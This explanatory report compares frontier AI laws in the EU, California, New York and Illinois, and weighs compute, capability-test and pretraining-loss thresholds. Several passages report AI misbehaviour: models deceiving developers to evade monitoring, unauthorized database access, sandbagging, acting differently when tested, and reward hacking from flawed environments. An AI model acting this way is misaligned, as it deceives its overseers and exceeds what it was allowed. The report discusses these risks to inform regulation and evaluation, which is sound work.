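| Maximum fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

All three allow only 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the report then goes to the police or another suitable authority. In New York, the 72 hours run from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or knows enough to reasonably believe so, which means a company can't extend the deadline by putting off a formal conclusion.

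The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement, which is closer to registering a business than to pre-approval licensing such as drug approval. Without a current statement on file, they may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state. The statement gives the company's names and addresses, its main owners and three people for officials to call. Because it concerns the company, a developer with a current statement can release new models without filing again unless the information changes. The act gives the new office no grounds to reject a complete statement because a model is dangerous.

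The penalty for ignoring the requirement is also low. After notice and a hearing, the office can penalize a company $1,000 for each day it goes without a statement. A full year of penalties would total $365,000, less than 0.1% of annual revenue for even the smallest company that has to file. The company would also owe its share of the office's running costs, which New York divides among the large developers. The office could make the requirement more demanding over time, since the act lets it prescribe what the statement contains and consider additional reporting rules.

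The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has a similar filing requirement and adds an independent audit, which California's legislators took out of their bill. In the version the state Senate passed, every large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor each year from 2028. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, but the developer can require the auditor to review them on its premises and can forbid copying. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

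An auditor would examine whether a company had published an adequate framework and followed it. The act does not require the auditor to judge whether the framework was strict enough to prevent a disaster. The audit requirement also applies only to companies that count as large frontier developers, so a company that undercounted its training compute and believed itself to be under 10^26 would have no auditor to correct the figure.

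Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that all three states let developers meet some state duties by following an equivalent federal standard instead. In California and New York, this applies only to incident reports, and New York also requires copies of whatever the developer sends to the federal government. Illinois would accept a federal standard in place of more of its law, but only if the standard also required independent audits.

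### Two models under five regimes

Suppose a company with annual revenue of $2 billion trains two general-purpose language models, one with 3 × 10^25 operations and the other with 2 × 10^26, and sells both in the EU and in all three states. The table shows what each regime would require. It includes the revoked American order for comparison and treats the New York and Illinois laws as fully in force.

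| Regime | Model of 3 × 10^25 | Model of 2 × 10^26 | Can the company release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Nothing | Report training plans, security and test results to the Commerce Department | Yes |
| EU AI Act | Notify within two weeks; evaluate, reduce risks, secure the model, report serious incidents | The same | Yes, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw it |
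| California | Nothing | Publish a framework and a transparency report; send summaries on internal use; report incidents within 15 days | Yes |
| New York | Nothing | As in California, with incident reports within 72 hours | Yes, with a company statement on file |
| Illinois | Nothing | As in New York, plus a yearly audit | Yes, with a company statement on file |

The smaller model takes slightly less compute to train than Llama 3.1 405B. In the United States, the company could train and sell it without telling any of these authorities about it. In the EU, the company would have the same duties for it as for a model trained with almost seven times the compute. If the company left the EU market, none of the compute-based duties in the table would apply to the smaller model.

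The European Commission would hear about the larger model around the start of training, perhaps months before release, while California might learn of it from the company's website on release day. The company would become a frontier developer as soon as it started the run, but SB 53 does not require it to announce the start. The company's summaries on internal use might mention the model earlier, if staff were already using it and the company had assessed the risks. New York and Illinois would already have a statement from the company, but their laws do not list individual models or training runs among its contents. The revoked federal order would have given American officials the kind of early notice about a particular model that the EU now gets, and no state has replaced that part of the order.

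If the company had earned only $200 million, its EU duties would be the same, but its state duties would be limited to publishing the short transparency report, reporting incidents and not making misleading statements. State law would not require a framework, a company statement in New York or Illinois, or an audit.

### What the duties have produced

Most of the information these laws generate goes to officials in confidence. California exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from its public records law, and New York and Illinois have similar exemptions. The public will get totals instead. Each year from January 1, 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymized information about the incidents it has reviewed. New York's office must do the same from 2028 and the Illinois agency from 2029. In December 2026, almost a year after SB 53 took effect, the first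 official summary of incident reports was therefore not yet due. California's Attorney General must also start reporting on whistleblower complaints from January 1, 2027.

The public can already read frameworks and transparency reports on the companies' websites. These are weak evidence that the law has changed anything, because the California legislature itself noted that the major developers were publishing frameworks before it acted. The bigger change is that a large developer that breaks its own framework now faces a fine, whereas previously it risked only embarrassment. In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three states, John Bailey calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

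Making companies' own promises binding has drawbacks. A developer that finds a commitment inconvenient can change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Developers also have reason to write vague commitments, because precise ones are easier to break. New York's law requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each topic, while California's requires it to describe only how it "approaches" them. It should become clear during 2027 whether New York's wording leads to more specific frameworks.

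Critics of SB 53 have focused on how compliance is checked. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, which leaves enforcement dependent on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The group campaigns for stricter rules, but the law's text supports this claim. SB 53 creates no inspectors and gives no agency the right to test a model. Its whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A training engineer who noticed that the compute total was wrong might not qualify, and would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

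After a year of experience with the law, some of its supporters have a similar concern. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, calls the law a critical first step and says that California will have to strengthen its system for evaluating models. It also calls on the state to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Some basic choices were still open in November 2026, including how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort the incident reports they receive. The report's authors are well informed but not detached, since several helped write the 2025 report that inspired the law, one has since joined the California office that receives the incident reports, and another has moved to Anthropic.

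The first problem with incident reports is the definition of an incident. All three states recognize four kinds of critical safety incident. The first two are theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model, which count only if they result in death or bodily injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

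Suppose that thieves copy the weights of the 2 × 10^26 model and nobody is hurt. California's SB 53 would not require the developer to report the theft itself, even though the law covers the model. A developer that had signed the EU's code of practice would have five days to report it. Or suppose that the model, while doing a routine task, breaks into another company's database and copies customer records. Ziosi and colleagues say that models have already accessed external databases without authorization. SB 53 would require a report only if the break-in caused catastrophic harm or involved deceiving the developer. The developer also makes the first judgment about whether a deception "materially" increased the risk, and if it decides not to report, the state is unlikely to learn of the incident and challenge that decision.

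A developer must publish a transparency report when it makes a model available to others, but the three laws do not count access for developing or evaluating the model. A company could therefore train a model with 10^27 operations, use it internally for a year to design the next one, and never publish a report on it. A large company's framework would have to cover this use, and the state would learn of any risk assessments from the company's quarterly summaries. The company would write those summaries itself, and they would be confidential.

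## Using measured capability as the trigger

Heim and Koessler propose using training compute to identify models that need closer scrutiny, and capability tests to decide how strictly to regulate them. Under a law that followed their advice, developers would have to test every model above a compute threshold, and their further duties would depend on whether the result exceeded a capability threshold.

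Suppose a law sets a compute threshold of 10^25 operations, above which developers must test their models and report the results. Its capability threshold is breaking into a simulated company network, a job that takes a human expert about 20 hours, in at least half of all attempts. One developer trains a model with 2 × 10^24 operations and doesn't have to test anything. A second uses 3 × 10^25, and its model breaks in once in 20 attempts, so the developer reports the result and has no further duties. A third uses the same amount of compute, but its model succeeds 14 times out of 20, so the developer must also protect the weights against theft, watch for customers planning attacks and report incidents. Under a law with only a compute threshold, the second and third developers would have had the same duties.

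This design limits the harm from setting the compute threshold too low, because a developer with a harmless model only has to pay for tests. It doesn't help if the threshold is too high, because nobody would find out through this law if the first developer's model could also break into the network.

The EU's AI Act partly relies on measured capability. A developer can use test results to argue that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses no systemic risk, but if the argument fails, the same articles of the Act apply however capable the model is.

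### How company frameworks use capability thresholds

Large developers already set capability thresholds for themselves in safety frameworks, which name abilities that would be too dangerous without safeguards. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, describes how the association's members test for these abilities and lists frameworks from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A model crosses one of the thresholds in the report if it could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

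For biological weapons, a company might start by comparing the new model's scores on biology benchmarks with those of an older model that it has already judged safe to release. If the new model consistently scores lower, the company can conclude that the model is below the threshold and stop testing. This comparison is usually enough for models behind the frontier.

If the new model scores higher, the company looks for a bottleneck, a missing skill that stops most people from carrying out an attack. If experts think novices fail mainly because they lack laboratory skills, for example, the company tests whether the model can guide a novice through laboratory protocols. If it can't, the bottleneck remains, and the model is still below the threshold.

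If a model passes this test, the company may then simulate the attack. It asks novices to carry out a harmless version of the main steps, some with the model's help and some without, and compares their success rates. If novices succeed much more often with the model's help, the model has crossed the threshold. Some frameworks then prescribe particular safeguards or security measures. Others require a second assessment, with safeguards in place, to decide whether the company can release the model. In practice, companies often run these tests in parallel, and they may add safeguards as a precaution before the simulation ends.

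California, New York and Illinois require large developers to follow their own frameworks, but the developers still choose the thresholds, design the tests and judge the results. A company can work with a word like "significantly" when it interprets the word for its own models, but if a statute attached a fine to that word, the first developer to get a bad result would have a strong incentive to dispute its meaning.

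### What a legal test has to specify

A test needs a defined task to be usable in law. Nobody can check whether a model helps a novice build a real biological weapon, so testers rely on substitutes, such as questions about hazardous knowledge or the simulated attack described above. The law, or a regulator acting under it, would have to specify the substitute and the result that crosses the threshold.

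A capability threshold would also need a margin for error. Suppose 4 of 40 novices succeed at the simulation without the model, and 10 of another 40 succeed with it. The success rate rises from 10% to 25%, but with groups this small, the 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from about -1 to 31 percentage points, so the result is consistent with the model making no difference. With 200 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would narrow to between 8 and 22 points. If the legal threshold were an increase of 10 points, even the larger trial wouldn't settle whether the model had crossed it. A cautious law could apply its duties whenever any part of the interval was above 10 points, while a more lenient one could apply them only when the whole interval was.

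The third requirement is an agreed level of elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out a model's ability. A model may score badly because the tester wrote poor prompts, gave it no tools or allowed it only one attempt. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) gave separate forecasts for low and high elicitation on the same benchmarks. A developer hoping to stay under a threshold would prefer the low-elicitation score. A law could stop the developer from relying on that score by specifying the tools and number of attempts, or by letting an independent tester choose them.

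Finally, the law must set a deadline for testing. The Frontier Model Forum notes that testing an early version on a benchmark may not be informative before fine-tuning. If the deadline is release, however, the developer may already have been using the model internally for months. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) describes a proposal from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that would make time for earlier tests by having companies wait a set number of days after training before using a new frontier model for AI research. A single test date would still not be enough if the developer kept training the model or gave it better tools after release.

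### How much computing the model gets during the test

An easily overlooked part of elicitation is choosing how much inference compute the model can use on each task. *More compute, more capability*, a 2026 study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), examined how this choice affects the scores of agents, which are models that work through a task on their own in many steps. Standard evaluations stop an agent when it has used a fixed number of tokens. The study raised this limit in stages and recorded scores on tasks in cybersecurity, software engineering, mathematics, academic subjects and healthcare. An agent can use the extra tokens on one longer attempt, in which it finds and fixes its own mistakes, or on several separate attempts.

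Scores generally rose with the token limit. On AISI's own set of narrow cyber tasks, agents solved about 8% of the tasks only when the limit was at least 10 million tokens, and some took up to 50 million. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on two software engineering benchmarks. On mathematics and academic questions, where the highest limit was 5 million, the gain was about 22%. But on a healthcare benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual limit, probably because extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running a program to see whether it crashes.

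Low token limits mainly affect the hardest tasks. Using 78 cyber tasks and 211 software tasks, the researchers compared the fewest tokens any agent had needed for a task with the time a skilled human would take. Tasks that take humans longer took agents more tokens. By AISI's rough figures, an agent needs millions of tokens for an hour of human work and billions for a week's work. AISI's simulated network attack, "The Last Ones", would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens. With a higher limit, the developer in this section's opening example, whose model broke in once in 20 attempts, might have had a very different result and very different duties.

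The token limit used in a test can determine whether a model crosses a legal threshold. AISI measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best recent models on cyber tasks, the estimate was about 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. These models would be well below an 8-hour legal threshold at the lower limit and well above it at the higher one. The limit also affects estimates of how fast AI is advancing, because newer models benefit more from extra tokens. For models released over the previous year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at the higher limit.

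A token count written into law would soon be out of date, as tokens become cheaper and users can afford more of them. AISI is instead trying to define a "minimum informative budget", the point at which more tokens no longer let a model solve harder tasks. Testing to that point needn't be expensive compared with training. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, an attempt that uses 50 million tokens would cost $500, and the billion tokens that one recent model used on an especially long programming task would cost $10,000.

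AISI's results also mean that a capability test is better at showing that a model has crossed a threshold than at showing that it hasn't. A model that breaks into the network under fair conditions has the capability, but one that fails may only have run out of tokens. This uncertainty about failures is a problem for any law that uses a low score to exempt a developer from duties.

### Saturated benchmarks and capability indices

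A benchmark becomes saturated when the strongest models get almost everything right. The reason it then stops being useful is clear from item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model's expected score on a benchmark depends on a(C − D), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If a(C − D) is 4, the model should score 98.2%, and if it rises to 6, 99.8%. This substantial gain in capability adds less than two percentage points, and a few badly written questions could hide it. A legal threshold tied to a single benchmark could therefore distinguish between models only while the benchmark was hard for them.

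One solution is to combine many benchmarks of different difficulty. Epoch AI does this in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses item response theory to give each model one score. Because the models tested on the old benchmarks are also tested on some of the new ones, Epoch AI can add harder benchmarks without starting a new scale. The index requires at least four benchmark results for each model.

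A threshold on a capability index still needs a margin for error. Suppose a law had set a threshold of 150 on Epoch AI's index in late 2025. Excluding GPT-5, which the scale fixes at exactly 150 as a reference point, the law would have covered five models if it used the best estimate of each score. If it required the whole confidence interval to be above 150, it would have covered only Gemini 3 Pro, whose interval ran from about 151.5 to 158.4. If it required only part of the interval to be above 150, it would have covered eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, which had a best estimate of only 145.3 but a wide interval.

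A more basic problem is that an index of general ability doesn't correspond to any particular danger. No one can say that models become able to help with a biological weapon at a score of 150, and a specialized biology model might be dangerous without doing well on the programming and mathematics benchmarks behind a general score. Companies can also train for benchmarks. Epoch AI warns that this may make some models look more capable than they are, and runs its own tests to reduce the problem. A legal threshold would instead give developers an incentive to make their models look weaker.

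Models can also score below their real ability even when the developer doesn't try to lower the score. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests may decline questions it could answer, so a tester who counts refusals as failures will underestimate its ability. Some models may deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. The Frontier Model Forum recommends checking for both, repeating tests with varied prompts and comparing different kinds of assessment. Conduct is even harder to test, because a model that can tell it is being tested may behave differently elsewhere. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November 2026 report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at the evaluation group METR, concluded that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure as they improved.

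### Pretraining loss as a rival measure

Pretraining loss avoids some of these difficulties because it directly measures how well a model does the task it learns in pretraining, which is predicting the next token. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its loss on one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token, so a 50% probability gives a loss of 0.69 and a 90% probability gives 0.11. Pretraining loss is the average over a large amount of text that the model did not train on. It is also called log-perplexity, because perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss.

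In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist disclosed the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 and argued for using them in shared safety standards (Pachocki, 2026). He acknowledged that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but considered shared measures urgent enough to justify publishing them. He suggested that developers adopt common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a particular milestone.

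This is stricter than a reporting trigger, because a developer that reached the limit would have to stop until it met the milestone. The commitment would be voluntary, though, and the developer would not need a license. A legislature could use loss less strictly, by requiring developers to notify an authority when a model's loss falls below a set figure.

For either purpose, loss is attractive because it reduces broad ability to one number and doesn't saturate as benchmarks do. A developer can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, and a sharp fall may indicate abilities that nobody has yet thought to test. Loss also reflects improvements in training methods, which a count of operations doesn't. For this reason, a METR staff member quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thought it much better than compute alone, though they were unsure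 that it was exactly the right measure.

OpenAI measured loss on a fixed set of text from its own code. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and groundbreaking results in mathematics began at about 0.76. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between about 0.70 and 0.68.

METR fitted a trend to the pretraining loss data. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, roughly seven times faster. Loss would take almost three years to fall from 0.76 to 0.70 at the earlier rate, but less than five months at the later one. An authority that planned to spend a year preparing for models at 0.70 could therefore find them in use before it was ready.

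The size of the acceleration is uncertain because the later trend rests on less than a year of data. METR estimated a range of about 4 to 10 times, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the debate. METR also found that capability scores had not accelerated as much, which suggests that a given fall in loss doesn't always bring the same gain in ability. Mowshowitz reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of OpenAI's curve may be an artifact of how the company measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but points out that the test set is small and that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

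*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four weaknesses that Pachocki himself named in the proposal. Pretraining losses are hard to compare between companies, and nobody knows how low they can go. They also don't show which specific dangerous capabilities a model has, and they don't reflect progress made outside pretraining. Larsen and colleagues think the comparison problem is fairly easy to solve, because a third party could build a single set of test text to use for all companies.

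### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded on December 4 by publishing the losses of Anthropic's own models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called loss an excellent research tool but found three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

The first is that loss does not register what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. These are the figures that 机器之心 took from his charts:

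| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on different text and in different units, so their models' losses can't be compared. Within OpenAI's models, though, a loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher on Anthropic's index. Anthropic has a stake in this argument and uses private tests in its index, but Epoch AI's public index ranks the two models in the same order, with GPT-4.5 at 137.2 and o3 at 146.8, and the confidence intervals did not overlap.

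Faisal quotes Kaplan as concluding that loss tends to set a lower bound on capability but no upper bound. Low loss is therefore a good reason for a regulator to examine a model, but a law shouldn't treat high loss as a reason to exempt a developer from testing. The law could cover models that either exceed a compute threshold or fall below a loss threshold.

The second drawback is that developers can game loss. According to 机器之心, Kaplan lists several ways to make loss look worse without weakening the finished model, such as changing the learning rate near the end of pretraining or training on objectives other than plain next-token prediction. Customers don't pay for low loss, so a developer gives up almost nothing by doing this. To lower its score on a capability index, a developer would have to weaken its product or lie about the results.

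Loss is easier to game than compute, because a developer can deliberately make a capable model score badly. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a developer builds a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any token containing that letter, and because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, its loss on ordinary text is infinite. An auditor would notice this at once, but subtler versions could be hard to tell apart from honest design choices. To detect those, auditors would need to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model briefly to recover abilities the developer had hidden.

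Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining alone may push developers toward riskier training. They could take a smaller pretrained model and improve it with much more reinforcement learning, in which a model can learn from a badly designed reward to seek high scores by unwanted means. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments (the simulated tasks in which a model earns rewards), and an error in any one of them can have this effect. As evidence, Kaplan cited an automated audit of four models that went through post-training at about the same time. The score for misaligned behavior was lower for larger models: 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 (the smallest), 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2 (the largest).

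That is thin evidence for the claim. It covers four models from one company, and it shows that larger models behaved better in an audit, not that more reinforcement learning makes a model behave worse. Kaplan calls it preliminary and notes that Fable 5.2 also scored highest for awareness of being tested, which may have inflated its result. Against the claim, OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can complete more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan expects the monitoring models to improve as well, and considers a limit on pretraining alone the greater risk.

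A limit might also only delay progress. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) relays Anthropic's point that companies could use the wait to find better training methods. Capabilities could then jump if the limit ended or one company broke it. Larsen and colleagues share this worry, and think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They still support the proposal as a first standard that companies could extend, provided a reasonable third party administers it.

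Most of these objections apply more strongly to a limit than to a reporting trigger. A developer that must stop at a loss of 0.70 has a strong reason to change how it trains or measures its models. If reaching that loss only required developers to send a notice, few would redesign a training run to avoid it.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning. He would add a capability index measured after post-training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He would also have independent evaluators work inside the companies to check the results.

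### Earlier warning or a closer measure

Capability tests come closest to measuring what the law is meant to address, but their results arrive late. Suppose a developer settles its plans in March, pretrains from April to July, continues with reinforcement learning until October and releases the model in December. It can estimate the training compute in March, and it can track the loss from April until pretraining ends in July. It can't run a full capability test until about October, and by then staff may have been using early versions for weeks.

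This delay affects which duties a capability threshold can sensibly trigger. If the developer had to secure the weights only after a bad test result, thieves could steal the pretrained model in August without the developer having broken any rule. Security duties therefore fit better with a compute threshold, because a developer knows before the weights exist that it will cross one. Restrictions on customers can wait for the tests, because customers have no access before December. Rules for internal use are harder to assign to either threshold, because they matter most for models that can speed up AI research, and a developer will want to use such a model as soon as it works.

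Capability results are also easier to dispute than compute estimates. Errors in a compute estimate only matter for models close to the threshold. A developer can challenge a capability test's task, tools, token limit, comparison group and statistics, and any of these might change the outcome. A secret test, like the classified cyber benchmark in the White House order of June 2026, makes it harder for developers to train for the questions, but prevents outsiders from checking whether the questions are good.

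Even unusually deep access doesn't settle such disputes. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an outside evaluation of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The evaluators could publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in more than one way, and researchers on both sides were very uncertain about how to put it together. If a fine had depended on that assessment, a judge would have needed to see the redacted material and then choose between experts who were unsure.

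A legislature can decide in advance whether the authority or the developer bears the burden of proof. If the authority must prove that a model has crossed a capability threshold, an inconclusive test leaves the developer free of the duty, so the developer benefits from weak elicitation. If every model above the compute threshold is instead presumed dangerous until tests show otherwise, an inconclusive test leaves the duty in place. That gives the developer a reason to pay for larger trials, but the developer still benefits from a low score, so someone else should choose the prompts, tools and token limit.

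## Why a fixed compute figure catches the wrong models over time

Most laws so far use a fixed training compute figure to select models for capability testing, but developers are learning to do more with less compute. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, took about 4 × 10^25 operations to train, four times the EU's threshold. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a developer could have matched that model in July 2026 with about 1.1 × 10^24 operations, roughly a ninth of the threshold. The AI Act would presume that the older model poses a systemic risk, but not the equally capable new one.

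A fixed figure also covers more models every year, because companies keep buying more computing power. Epoch AI projected how many models would exceed various thresholds and concluded that regulators would have to either handle a large number of models or raise the threshold over time. Raising it would keep the workload manageable, but the law would then miss even more efficiently trained models.

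### The same capability for less compute

Algorithmic efficiency improves when developers find better model designs, cleaner data or better training methods. These gains are hard to measure because companies have usually increased compute at the same time, so either change could explain a stronger model.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, separated the two effects. They put 179 models on a single capability scale, using results from 38 benchmarks, and related each model's score to its training compute:

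capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much capability extra compute adds, and b is the quality of the training methods. They estimated k from three families of Llama models, since the models in a family share the same methods and differ mainly in compute. The average was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 points of capability. They found that b rose by 0.297 points a year among frontier models. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77, and e^1.77 is about 6, so a year of better methods raised capability about as much as a sixfold increase in compute.

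The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore falls by a factor of 6 each year. A capability that needs 10^26 operations in December 2026 would need about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two. It would fall below 10^25 in about 15 months, around March 2028.

The sixfold rate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues' estimates ranged from no improvement to 50-fold a year, depending mostly on the value of k:

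| Yearly efficiency gain | Basis | Compute needed after one year | Time to fall from 10^26 to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Bottom of the range | 10^26 | Never |
| 4-fold | Llama 2 family | 2.5 × 10^25 | 20 months |
| 6-fold | Average of three families | 1.7 × 10^25 | 15 months |
| 20-fold | Llama 3.1 family | 5 × 10^24 | 9 months |
| 50-fold | Top of the range | 2 × 10^24 | 7 months |

The Llama 3.1 family gave the lowest k, 0.12. A low k implies fast efficiency gains, because if extra compute adds little capability, better methods must explain more of the progress. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of this result but had no strong reason to exclude it. Each family contained only four models, all from Meta.

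An experiment on small models suggests a much slower rate. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models on different combinations of published training recipes and public data sets, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. At 10^19 operations, better data made training 12 times more efficient over the period, and better recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient. If those gains multiply, training became about 44 times more efficient in six years, or 1.9 times a year. At that rate, the compute needed for a given capability would take more than three and a half years to fall from 10^26 to 10^25 operations.

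The two results may not conflict. Patel and Han tested pretraining alone, with public methods, at a ten-millionth of the compute in California's threshold. Many improvements help large training runs more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers: a mixture-of-experts design might improve efficiency 1.1-fold at 10^20 operations and fourfold at 10^25. If this pattern is common, small experiments understate the gains near the legal thresholds. The decay would also slow over time, because a capability that already needs only 10^23 operations benefits less from the next improvement. Ho and colleagues assumed the same rate at every scale because they had too little data to test for a difference.

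Even under the central estimate, a developer could make a lot of progress without ever crossing a threshold. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 points a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Better methods alone added about 0.3 points a year. A company that trained one model a year, each with 9 × 10^25 operations, would therefore improve at more than half the pace of the frontier, and none of its models would be a frontier model under American state law. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes a somewhat larger share of overall progress to algorithms, perhaps 60% or 80%.

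Efficiency may also be improving faster than before. Epoch AI reported in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The speedup roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. It does not prove that efficiency improved faster, since companies were also spending more on compute.

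### Post-training, distillation and synthetic data

Developers now have several ways to improve a model, with very different effects per operation, so two models with the same total compute can differ widely in capability. If every developer's methods improved at the same rate, the models with the most compute would still be the most capable, and a legislature could correct for the improvement by lowering the threshold on a schedule. An Epoch AI article written with contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter distinguishes these two cases and concludes that simple updates to a threshold would probably not be enough.

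When the EU drafted the AI Act, pretraining took 90% to 99% of a model's training compute. Reinforcement learning has since made the remainder far more important. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI built o1, its first large reasoning model, by training GPT-4o further with less than a tenth of the compute used for pretraining. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and from 50% to 95% on difficult competition mathematics. According to Epoch AI, spending the same compute on more pretraining would have changed the scores very little.

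Part of o1's gain came from using more compute at inference, and OpenAI has not published its training figures, so DeepSeek's R1-Zero provides clearer evidence. Its score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning, which took about a fifth as much compute as pretraining.

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) cites an estimate that reasoning models perform as well as ordinary models trained with ten times as much compute on certain science and mathematics benchmarks. A developer could pretrain a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and add 9 × 10^23 of reinforcement learning, for a total of 9.9 × 10^24, just below the EU's threshold of 10^25. On those benchmarks, the model would perform like an ordinary model trained with about 10^26. The gain might be much smaller on tasks where answers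 are harder to check.

Multiplying this tenfold gain by the sixfold yearly rate would probably count some of the gain from reinforcement learning twice, because Ho and colleagues' data already include reasoning models.

Their estimate leaves out distillation, because they removed from the data any models that had learned from a larger "teacher". DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the teacher's training compute. DistilBERT was tiny by current standards, so the same ratio may not hold for a modern chatbot. If it did, a teacher trained with 2 × 10^26 operations could produce a student trained with 6 × 10^24, which is below both the EU's and California's thresholds.

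Distillation is now routine. Meta trained the smaller Llama 4 models partly by distilling them from the larger Behemoth, and other companies have reason to do the same because small models are faster and cheaper to run. The models most people use may therefore get much of their ability from compute counted in another model's total.

Synthetic data have a similar effect when a stronger model writes them. Microsoft trained phi-4 on data that GPT-4o helped produce, and generating that data took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining phi-4. The EU generally counts this compute and the Biden order did not, but neither rule accounts for the quality of the model that writes the data. A billion words from GPT-4o could add about as much to the total as a billion from a much weaker model, even if the model trained on them learned very different things.

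Developers also use models in training in ways that are hard to classify. The Chinese model Kimi K2 learned partly in practice environments that other models had designed, including the tools, tasks and grading rules. OpenAI researchers credited reward models with helping to win a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. A broader definition than the European Commission's could count the compute used to train reward models, but a regulator still could not tell from the total how much each operation had contributed to the model's abilities.

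### Computing used after training

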